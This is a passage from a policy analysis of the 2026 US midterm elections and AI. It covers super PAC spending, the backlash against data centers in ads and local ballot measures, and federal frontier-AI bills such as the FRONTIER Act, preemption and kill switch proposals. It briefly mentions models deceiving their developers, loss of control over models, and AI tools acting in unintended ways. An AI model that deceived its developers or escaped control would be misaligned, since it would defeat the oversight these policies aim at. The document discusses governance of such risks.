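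A fairer test would compare candidates with others from their own party on the same ballot. If Graham received clearly fewer votes than the Republicans running for other statewide offices in South Carolina, something about her or her campaign reduced her support. Data centers would be one of the likelier reasons, particularly if the gap were widest around Spartanburg.

### How each side explained the result

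Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Gage quotes the network's leader, Brad Carson, as saying, "We showed our might". Public First's claim is fair if it means that Leading the Future failed to build a reputation for winning. Carson's is harder to accept, since most of Public First's Republicans lost and the wave would have carried many of its Democrats anyway.

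Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It had $34 million on hand in late October, so it could have spent much more on close races. Sledge reports that industry observers think the super PACs held back because they had realized how unpopular AI was. The network may also have been saving money for 2028. Either way, legislators have seen that it will not necessarily step in to help an ally who is at risk of losing.

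Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". But voters also rejected many wealthy donors and candidates who had no particular connection to AI policy. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists Musk's choice in Texas and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who lost their own races. AI money may be toxic, but it is hard to tell from this election because so much other money failed too.

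### Whether AI safety can stay bipartisan

Public First wants both parties to support AI safety, but the election left it with fewer Republican allies in Congress. That is a setback even if AI had nothing to do with why the others lost. Public First's donors now have to decide whether to keep funding Republican campaigns or rely on the party that won.

Supporters of AI safety laws have strong reasons to keep seeking Republican support. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. A strict safety law that Trump opposed would therefore need many Republican votes. Some Republican support might also protect the law from later repeal.

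Republican votes may be within reach, since the parties' average scores on Newsweek's scorecard were close on everything except data centers. But parties with close averages can still disagree, because a party whose members all score 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5. Many members may also have said little about frontier AI. If so, the parties have not divided over safety mainly because they have not yet had to vote on it.

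The argument for a more partisan strategy is that AI legislation needs a party that wants credit for it, and so far neither party owns the issue. According to Gage, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeed, Democrats will have a reputation to protect and a reason to pass legislation. Guardrails has nonetheless opposed at least one Democrat, Gomez.

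The danger is that AI becomes a Democratic issue because of data centers, the one AI subject on which the parties already disagree. Republicans who defend construction might then oppose anything called AI regulation, including safety tests unrelated to electricity bills. Democrats could settle for rules on who pays for the power.

The campaign against AI money could also hurt Public First. Transformer's tracker labels both Public First and Guardrails Alliance "pro-safety", but much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic and its staff. An opponent could accuse a candidate who supports safety rules of siding with Anthropic, much as Andrews attacked Graham over OpenAI's president. Voters who have learned to distrust AI money may not distinguish between the companies it comes from.

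Legislators could limit the damage by putting rules for frontier AI and rules for data centers in separate bills. A Republican who had promised voters a new data center could then support safety tests without breaking that promise. The vote would also show whether the division over data centers had spread to model safety.

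## Data centers in campaign ads, governors' races and local ballots

In 2026, most voters encountered AI as a dispute over data centers and the electricity, water and land they use. By the end of October, campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general election ads about data centers, more than twice what AI super PACs spent on federal races. On November 3, voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. None of the 41 measures imposed a duty on companies that develop AI models.

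### From Virginia to the Rust Belt

This message had its first big win in November 2025. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia by linking high utility bills to a call for data centers to "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. That same month, anger over bills helped Democrats take a utility regulator's seat in Georgia, according to *Data centers give Democrats an advantage as midterms approach* (2026), from the political blog Messaging Matters.

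GZERO Media reports that electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025 and that data centers accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand. Prices also depend on fuel and grid maintenance, so data centers did not necessarily cause 40% of the price increase. Still, candidates could now point to a data center and blame it for part of voters' electricity bills.

Local votes on data centers were rare at first. As of early April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five for the whole year. One had just passed in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% voted to require public approval before the city could create special tax districts costing more than $10 million. In June, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers. Inside Towers, in *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*, believed it was the first permanent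 ban approved by American voters.

Politicians who had welcomed the industry began to change position. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who declared the state "all in on AI" in 2025, called for new guardrails the next year. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had spent years promoting the state to technology companies, paused permits for new data centers until regulators had studied their effects on the grid, water and local communities (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*). President Trump's pollster then advised Republican candidates to stress the conditions they would put on development, according to *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide* (Isenstadt, 2026). Trump himself posted that communities that didn't want data centers would end up "backwards and poor".

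Most of the advertising came late. By early September, the tracking firm AdImpact had counted $7.6 million of television ads about data centers, according to MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026). Less than two months later, the firm's total was $173 million, as Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*. The two totals may not cover exactly the same kinds of ads, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

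Democrats spent $140 million of the total and Republicans $28 million. About $95 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. One state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs attracted over $4 million, split about evenly between the parties. AdImpact found no commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers.

### What the ads said

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, searched television and radio captions and online ad libraries from July to October. Its report *The AI Election* (2026) lists ads about "tech accountability" in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Democratic campaigns ran them in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28, so both parties must have run them in 17.

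The group compares this with 2020 to 2024, when it says Democrats and their allies ran two ads that mentioned Big Tech. The subject clearly became much more common, but comparing the two figures, which differ by a factor of 68, exaggerates the increase. The newer figure counts races rather than ads, and it comes from a longer list of search terms that includes "data center", "surveillance" and "kids online". A 2022 ad about protecting children online would not have been included in the earlier count unless it mentioned Big Tech.

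The most common ads tied technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. The table gives examples from Tech Oversight and an ad quoted in Newsweek by Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate race. The last column shows what kind of law would address each complaint.

| Theme | Example | Law that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Household bills | Mary Peltola in Alaska blamed data centers for rising bills | Rules on who pays for power |
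| Tax breaks | Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion | Repeal of the tax breaks |
| Political donations | James Talarico in Texas attacked Ken Paxton's donations from the technology industry | Campaign finance rules |
| Health coverage | Ads linked AI to denied insurance claims | Rules for insurers |
| Danger from AI itself | Some candidates warned of AI's dangers | Possibly safety tests or incident reports |

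Tech Oversight lists warnings about AI among the newer themes, but its headline figures do not show how many ads contained one. Its search would also have tended to miss these ads, because the published list of terms does not include "artificial intelligence" or "superintelligence". The group could have overlooked an ad that said only that people might lose control of AI. The 136 races are good evidence that candidates attacked technology companies, but they provide almost no evidence about how many campaigned on catastrophic risk.

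One late campaign dealt more directly with AI regulation. Tomorrow Together planned to spend $4 million attacking four House Republicans for a 2025 vote on a budget bill that would have blocked state AI rules for ten years. In the group's polls of those districts, voters were more concerned about efforts to block state rules than about data centers, according to Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*. The group had an interest in that result because it wanted to run the ads. If independent pollsters found the same, candidates would have a popular way to defend state safety laws without mentioning data centers.

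### Whether the message worked

Tech Oversight argues that more than 100 Democratic campaigns would not have chosen this message unless it worked, because campaigns test their messages before paying to air them. But campaigns share consultants and copy ads that appear to succeed elsewhere, so one promising poll could have influenced dozens of them. Reason reported that operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and that some candidates were moving away from the subject.

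Democrats who featured data centers in their ads did worse than those who avoided the subject, but this may not support the operatives, because the two groups were probably running in very different places. Tech Oversight found its themes in every toss-up race for governor, 86% of toss-up Senate races and 74% of the districts House Democrats had made a priority to flip. Democrats in safe seats had little reason to pay for such ads.

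Suppose ten Democrats in safe seats run no ads on data centers and each win 65% of the vote. Ten others, in close races, run the ads, each gain one point from them and finish with 51%. The candidates who ran the ads did 14 points worse on average than those who didn't, even though the ads helped each of them.

Adjusting for how each district usually votes would remove much, but not all, of this problem. A candidate who is behind may be more willing to try a new message, and Republican groups spend most of their money in the same close races.

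A better comparison is between two neighboring counties that vote in the same Senate race but receive their television broadcasts from different cities. If one county saw many more ads about data centers and the Democrat gained more there than next door, the ads would be a likely cause, provided the counties saw similar ads on other subjects.

### How 40 of 41 adds up

A "yes" vote limited data centers in some towns and allowed them in others, so Ballotpedia counted which side won instead of how many measures passed. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results:

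| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved nonbinding statements against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
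| Rejected nonbinding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezoning or land-use changes | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| Rejected terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 | North Dakota |

The first seven rows add up to 27 approved limits on data centers, and the next three add up to 13 rejected proposals in favor of them. The last row is the exception. The 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois also match the state totals in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

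Nine of the 41 measures were nonbinding, including all seven in Illinois, which makes the record less sweeping than it sounds. More than half of the 41 were in Ohio, including four on separate pieces of land in one city, Wilmington. Some of the other measures allow a good deal of building. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, a project needs voters' approval only if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over 500,000 gallons of water a day.

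Published totals vary. Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures, also with all but one going against development. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) brings Ballotpedia's total to 47, with 46 results against development, by including six votes from earlier in the year. Four more votes were due in December. The advocacy outlet More Perfect Union also reported 47 but called them all moratoriums, though only three of the November measures were.

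More Perfect Union's *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counted 265,967 votes on these measures, 77% of them for restricting development in some way. These voters were not a random sample of Americans, because they lived in places where a developer had a plan, residents had collected signatures or local officials had decided to hold a vote. But the result fits national polling, in which large majorities also opposed a data center nearby.

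Voters opposed data centers mostly for local reasons. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. When political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked Americans to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% cited environmental harm and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

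Local bans can last, but some may not survive in court. A supporter of Monterey Park's ban told Governing, a magazine about state and local government, that future city councils could not overturn it, even if developers funded friendly candidates. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that a judge let another referendum go ahead earlier in the year but warned that the result could be invalid.

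### The exception in Harwood

Harwood, North Dakota, has about 940 residents and a large data center under construction. The mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a resident and software developer, told Rogelberg (2026, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*) that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Swartz helped found a group called Voices of Harwood. By January, the group had drafted an amendment to the town's charter, which it considered stronger than an ordinary local law.

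Before approving a large project, the amendment would have required the city to commission an independent review of the technical information, release more of it to the public and hold at least one hearing, then publish written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. It included no ban, and its rules would have applied only to future projects, so Applied Digital could have finished its data center whether or not the amendment passed, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Amanda Greenwood, 2026).

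Voters rejected the amendment 325 to 105. Mayor Blake Hankey had argued that it would burden other businesses and cost too much for such a small city. Supporters blamed the defeat on a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

The vote can't show that Harwood supports data centers, even though headlines reported it that way. Someone who disliked the project could have rejected the amendment because it came too late to stop it, or because they agreed with the mayor about the cost. Of the measures on the November ballot, this one came closest to testing support for careful review, which is roughly what AI safety advocates want for models. The result weakly suggests that a ban can win voters' support more easily than a procedure, but one town of 430 voters is far too little evidence to be sure.

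### Three new governors

Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and their platforms included hard-line positions against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These states matter more to AI companies than the towns with ballot measures do. The market intelligence company Cleanview found that Texas had more planned data centers than any other state and Ohio had 140. Georgia is among the world's fastest-growing data center hubs, according to Lansing's *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (2026).

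In Texas, the new governor would find it easier to extend Abbott's pause on permits, or to add conditions once the audit is finished, than to start a new policy.

In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads across all races and Republicans spent nothing. An October Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction. Campaigners had proposed a statewide ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and needed 413,487 signatures by July 1. The proposal did not reach voters in November, so the new governor has no binding vote that requires a pause.

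Georgia's governor will have less direct control over electricity bills, because voters elect the state's utility commissioners separately. In all three states, Republicans kept at least one chamber of the legislature, so new taxes or construction limits will probably need some Republican votes. The governors can still veto new tax breaks.

The three winners take office in January 2027, so it is too early to say whether they will keep their promises. Even if they do, a moratorium or a fairer electricity rate won't give state officials the right to inspect a model or see its test results.

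### Whether limits on building make AI safer

People who fear catastrophic AI have a reasonable case for supporting these limits. Companies need a lot of computing power to develop and run frontier models, so a shortage of buildings and electricity could slow them down. That would give researchers more time to learn to control advanced AI and legislators more time to regulate it. Data centers are also hard to hide, and thousands of people are already willing to organize against them. An AI safety movement would struggle to recruit as many supporters by explaining how models deceive their developers.

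A local limit slows AI less if it moves a project than if it stops one. Applied Digital told Rogelberg that it chose Harwood partly for its "pro-business landscape", which suggests that a hostile vote in one town makes a friendlier town more attractive. But the company also wanted a cool climate and access to energy, and few places have plenty of both. A developer who loses a good site may wait longer for a grid connection elsewhere.

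Even real losses of computing capacity may cause only short delays. If a company's computing power doubles every year and construction limits permanently leave it with 10% less than it would otherwise have, it would reach any given level about eight weeks late. A nationwide halt would be much more serious because it could slow the growth itself. For the same reason, a long pause in Texas would probably affect frontier AI more than all the local measures of November 2026 combined. It might also push construction to countries with weaker oversight of AI.

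The local limits are poorly designed for safety because they were written with other aims. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. By a rough estimate, 25 megawatts could run and cool 18,000 AI chips of a kind common in 2024. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about five months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. A data center within the Ohio limit could therefore train a model that California considers a frontier model.

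Land-use rules can also miss the company that trains the AI model. In Harwood, Applied Digital is overseeing construction and Oracle will use the computing power. If Oracle rents that power to an AI developer, the AI developer may never need the town's permission.

Some evidence suggests that anger about data centers could spread to AI policy. The political scientists who ran the Massachusetts survey argue that this anger gives Democrats in Congress an electoral reason to regulate AI. Curi reports that Tomorrow Together's polls found broad support both for making data centers cover utility costs and for holding AI companies liable for harm. But poll support for both policies does not show that people who campaign for one will work for the other.

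AI companies might also satisfy people who live near data centers without making their models safer. After the election, OpenAI and others were trying to rebrand their construction projects and promising perks to local communities, Rogelberg reports. A company that pays for its own power, recycles its water and funds a school would address many of the complaints in the ads. Some opponents would then drop their opposition, and safety advocates who had relied on them would lose allies.

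Safety advocates who join the fight against data centers might gain supporters in Ohio towns but also lose Republican votes in Congress, where the parties already disagree about data centers. Local opposition is fairly bipartisan. In the Massachusetts survey, 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community.

Data centers and AI safety can compete for legislators' limited time, and a governor who has cut electricity bills may feel that a promise to act on AI has been kept. Murray Edelman's work on symbolic politics suggests that much of the public might agree. But the two issues do not always compete. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act and promised to make data centers pay more taxes, and Micah Lasher supported both the act and a data center moratorium. New York may be unusual, since its safety bill passed before data centers became a major campaign issue.

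The 2027 state legislative sessions will provide better evidence for or against the coalition argument. It will look stronger if lawmakers who sponsor data center limits are also more likely than others in their party to sponsor frontier AI bills. Researchers would need to check whether those lawmakers supported AI safety before the backlash, as Lasher did.

States could also tie data center subsidies to AI safety. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of very large data centers to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. A state could use the same method to require outside safety audits of any frontier AI developer that uses a subsidized data center. Companies could avoid the condition by giving up the tax break or building elsewhere, but it would at least put a duty on the developer of the model. It would also require officials who can judge the quality of an audit,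 which most towns don't have.

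## What Congress and the White House did before and after the 2026 vote

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to test frontier models or report dangerous incidents, but it had also refused to stop states from writing such laws. The White House had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days without any new law. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI. To pass a bill, they will need votes from some Republican senators, and then either President Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override his veto.

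### The fight over state laws

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed it, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

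According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), the White House next tried to add the ban to a defense bill, and when that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to take action against states with AI laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the department has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrides it.

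The first two attempts at preemption offered supporters of AI safety nothing in return. On June 4, 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that paired preemption with safety rules for large developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their Great American AI Act would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety rules.

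Safety groups liked the draft's rules but opposed its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who leads both Public First and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that, as written, its preemption made it worse than nothing.

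Timing was another problem. Preemption would have begun quickly, but the federal rules relied on certified assessors and methods for measuring loss of control that did not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that state laws would be gone before anything had replaced them.

Trahan's office answered part of this criticism in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). State attorneys general would share the power to enforce the federal rules and could keep enforcing them if the federal government lost interest. That would make the law more durable, but it would not let a state add a rule that Congress had left out.

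Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption of state laws. The change helped win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. States could still address most popular worries about AI, including by protecting children and regulating how businesses use it. But they would have lost much of their power over catastrophic risk, because they could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about such risk, outside audits or incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

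### Licensing in practice

Until the spring of 2026, White House officials mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI and concentrated on blocking state safety laws. Bullock dates the change in approach to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The election does not seem to have been the main reason for the change.

In early June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI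 Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

No rule required Anthropic or OpenAI to get a license, meaning permission in advance, to release a model, but both now knew that the government could take a model off the market afterward. That gives a company good reason to show officials a model before releasing it and wait until they seem satisfied. Export controls are meant to govern what foreigners receive, but they can also affect American customers, because a company can't easily offer a model online while keeping every foreigner out.

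This went further against a frontier company than California's or New York's law allows, because neither lets officials stop a release. The withdrawal came two months after the Mythos announcement, sooner than Congress could have passed a bill.

A policy made this quickly is also easy to reverse. The department lifted its restriction after 19 days, and Trump or a later president could revoke the order in an afternoon. The public might not notice if officials became more lenient. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of the order by the Federation of American Scientists, argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

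The policy also has few natural defenders, because companies can't invest in meeting a standard they haven't seen and auditors can't build a business on checking it. It lacked secure funding too. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* points out that the order could not fund the government's AI testing office without Congress. The June draft would have given the office $300 million.

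Companies also have reason to want more predictable rules. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the court review that usually applies to agency decisions. A safety law could give the government a clearer power to stop dangerous models and give companies a fairer way to challenge how that power is used.

### Why no safety law passed before the midterms

In February, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one measure that Congress had enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but did not require frontier developers to make their models safer.

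House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month and shortly before Congress's summer recess. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to amend it in September, adding language on containing models, and vote on it that month. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

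By mid-September, even a small measure looked difficult to pass. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them.

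Congress had been arguing about AI rules since 2025, so the calendar can't be the whole explanation. Preemption, which means overriding state laws with federal ones, divided people who might otherwise have agreed. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators want safety rules but will not override state laws, 35 will accept safety rules only if they override state laws, and 25 oppose both versions. Three-quarters would accept some safety law, but neither version gets a majority.

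Many companies wanted federal law to preempt state AI laws so that they would not have to follow different rules in each state, and Trump's officials wanted preemption to speed up innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Many Democrats and safety groups objected, as did some conservatives. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

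DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that some Democrats wanted to compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping rules. The commission was preparing policies for a Democratic majority, and its members could reasonably expect to write a stronger bill in 2027, so they had a reason to wait for the election. Republican leaders had little reason to hurry either, since most of their work on AI had aimed to promote it.

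**Lobbying.** Both supporters and opponents of strict rules pressed lawmakers. Carson's group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, just before she released a draft with a partial ban. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

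Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The episode fits Culpepper's argument that businesses have less power when the public is watching. But the people who objected were mostly safety advocates who read bills closely, so the episode is weak evidence about whether ordinary voters were watching.

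President Trump repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Members of Congress who supported a strict bill would therefore have risked a fight with companies or allies over a measure he would probably have vetoed. He might have signed a bill that preempted state laws, but it would have lost many of the Democratic votes it needed.

Preemption and Trump's opposition were probably the most damaging of these obstacles, and an extra month in session would not have settled either. By late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Public attention to AI was reaching Congress mainly as complaints about electricity bills.

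### What the Democrats plan

Democrats won control of Congress, so from January their committee chairs can compel AI executives to testify and hand over documents without needing Trump's agreement. In October, senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking them to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools acted in unintended ways. Democrats were then in the minority, and the companies could ignore their letter more easily than a subpoena.

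Legislation is less certain. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm, and electricity costs. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, listed protection from higher energy costs among his priorities. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a single large House bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Both plans respond to campaign issues, but neither would make an AI model safer.

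Trahan plans to update the FRONTIER Act, which is still the most detailed proposal on catastrophic risk. It expires with the current Congress in January, so she will have to reintroduce it.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties:

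- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also have to let a licensed outside organization assess their safety at any time.

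Most violations could cost $1 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about 1.8% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion.

The bill would also be more likely to cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this applies even if no one is hurt.

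In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require the secretary to make a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The company could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the government would lose some of the freedom it used in June, but it would gain a power that a court is more likely to uphold and that a later president could not revoke alone.

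The bill has some weak points. The outside organizations would judge whether a company had done enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected enormous economic benefits from its model could argue that quite a high risk was acceptable. The company would also choose and presumably pay its own assessor, as companies did with the auditors who were compromised before the Enron scandal. The bill tries to limit this problem by licensing assessors and requiring annual government reports on whether they remain independent.

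A new under secretary of commerce would write the most important rules, including the minimum contents of a safety plan. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill creates this position in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the official, so Trump's administration would choose who holds the job until January 2029. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

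Trahan's planned update is stricter. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well as critical incidents. If a developer had not done enough about catastrophic risk, the government could order specific fixes or pause the model. Trahan writes that requirements like those in the July bill once seemed the most supporters could get from a Republican Congress, and are now the starting point. The election seems to have changed what she is asking for, although the summer's incidents and months of comments on the bill also influenced the update.

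### Rival plans

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, a second bipartisan group in the House, published their own outline for AI safety legislation on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Competing plans could improve the final law, but they could also let members support AI safety in general while opposing whichever bill comes to a vote.

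*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another November plan, borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do in large banks. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the plan would have the government define which models are dangerous before it judges a company's safeguards. Six months is very little time to write the scale, because researchers still disagree about how to measure loss of control.

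Other proposals focus on preventing a model's release. Anthropic's October draft would have let the government block the launch of a model that posed a catastrophic risk, with casualty and damage thresholds much the same as SB 53's, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim argued that the draft could nonetheless make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today if its conditions replaced broader powers like those the Commerce Department used in June.

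A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Kennedy's version would have the company hold the kill switch. That could help if the company lost control of its model and wanted to stop it, but not if the company disagreed that the model was dangerous.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would enforce or use it | Does it cover catastrophic risk? |
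|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports | Commerce Department, US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Yes |
| Trahan's update | Add evaluators inside companies, near-miss reports, and orders to fix or pause models | Federal government, with independent evaluators | Yes |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Match required safeguards to a model's hazard level | Federal agencies and resident examiners | Yes |
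| Anthropic's October draft | Allow the blocking of dangerous launches | Federal government | Yes |
| House kill switch bill | Allow shutdown or restriction of risky models | Federal government | Yes, in an emergency |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Require companies to have a kill switch | Companies would control the switch | Partly |
| Liability bills | Clarify when companies must pay for harm | Courts, mainly through lawsuits | Indirectly |
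| Electricity cost bills | Protect households from data center costs | Probably energy regulators | No |

Liability could make companies more careful about all kinds of harm, including some that no regulator has thought of. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. Some catastrophes would also leave nobody able to sue.

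### Sixty votes, or sixty-seven

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. *The End of an Era* (2026) counted 54 Democratic seats on November 5, with Mississippi and Alaska undecided, so the Democrats should end up with 54 to 56. They could also hold as many as 261 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

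| | Senate, with 54 Democrats | Senate, with 56 Democrats | House, with 261 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans needed to pass a bill | 6 of 46 | 4 of 44 | None |
| Republicans needed to override a veto | 13 of 46 | 11 of 44 | 29 of 174 |

These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill, which is doubtful because the party was divided in June. Each Democrat who votes against it raises the number of Republicans needed by one.

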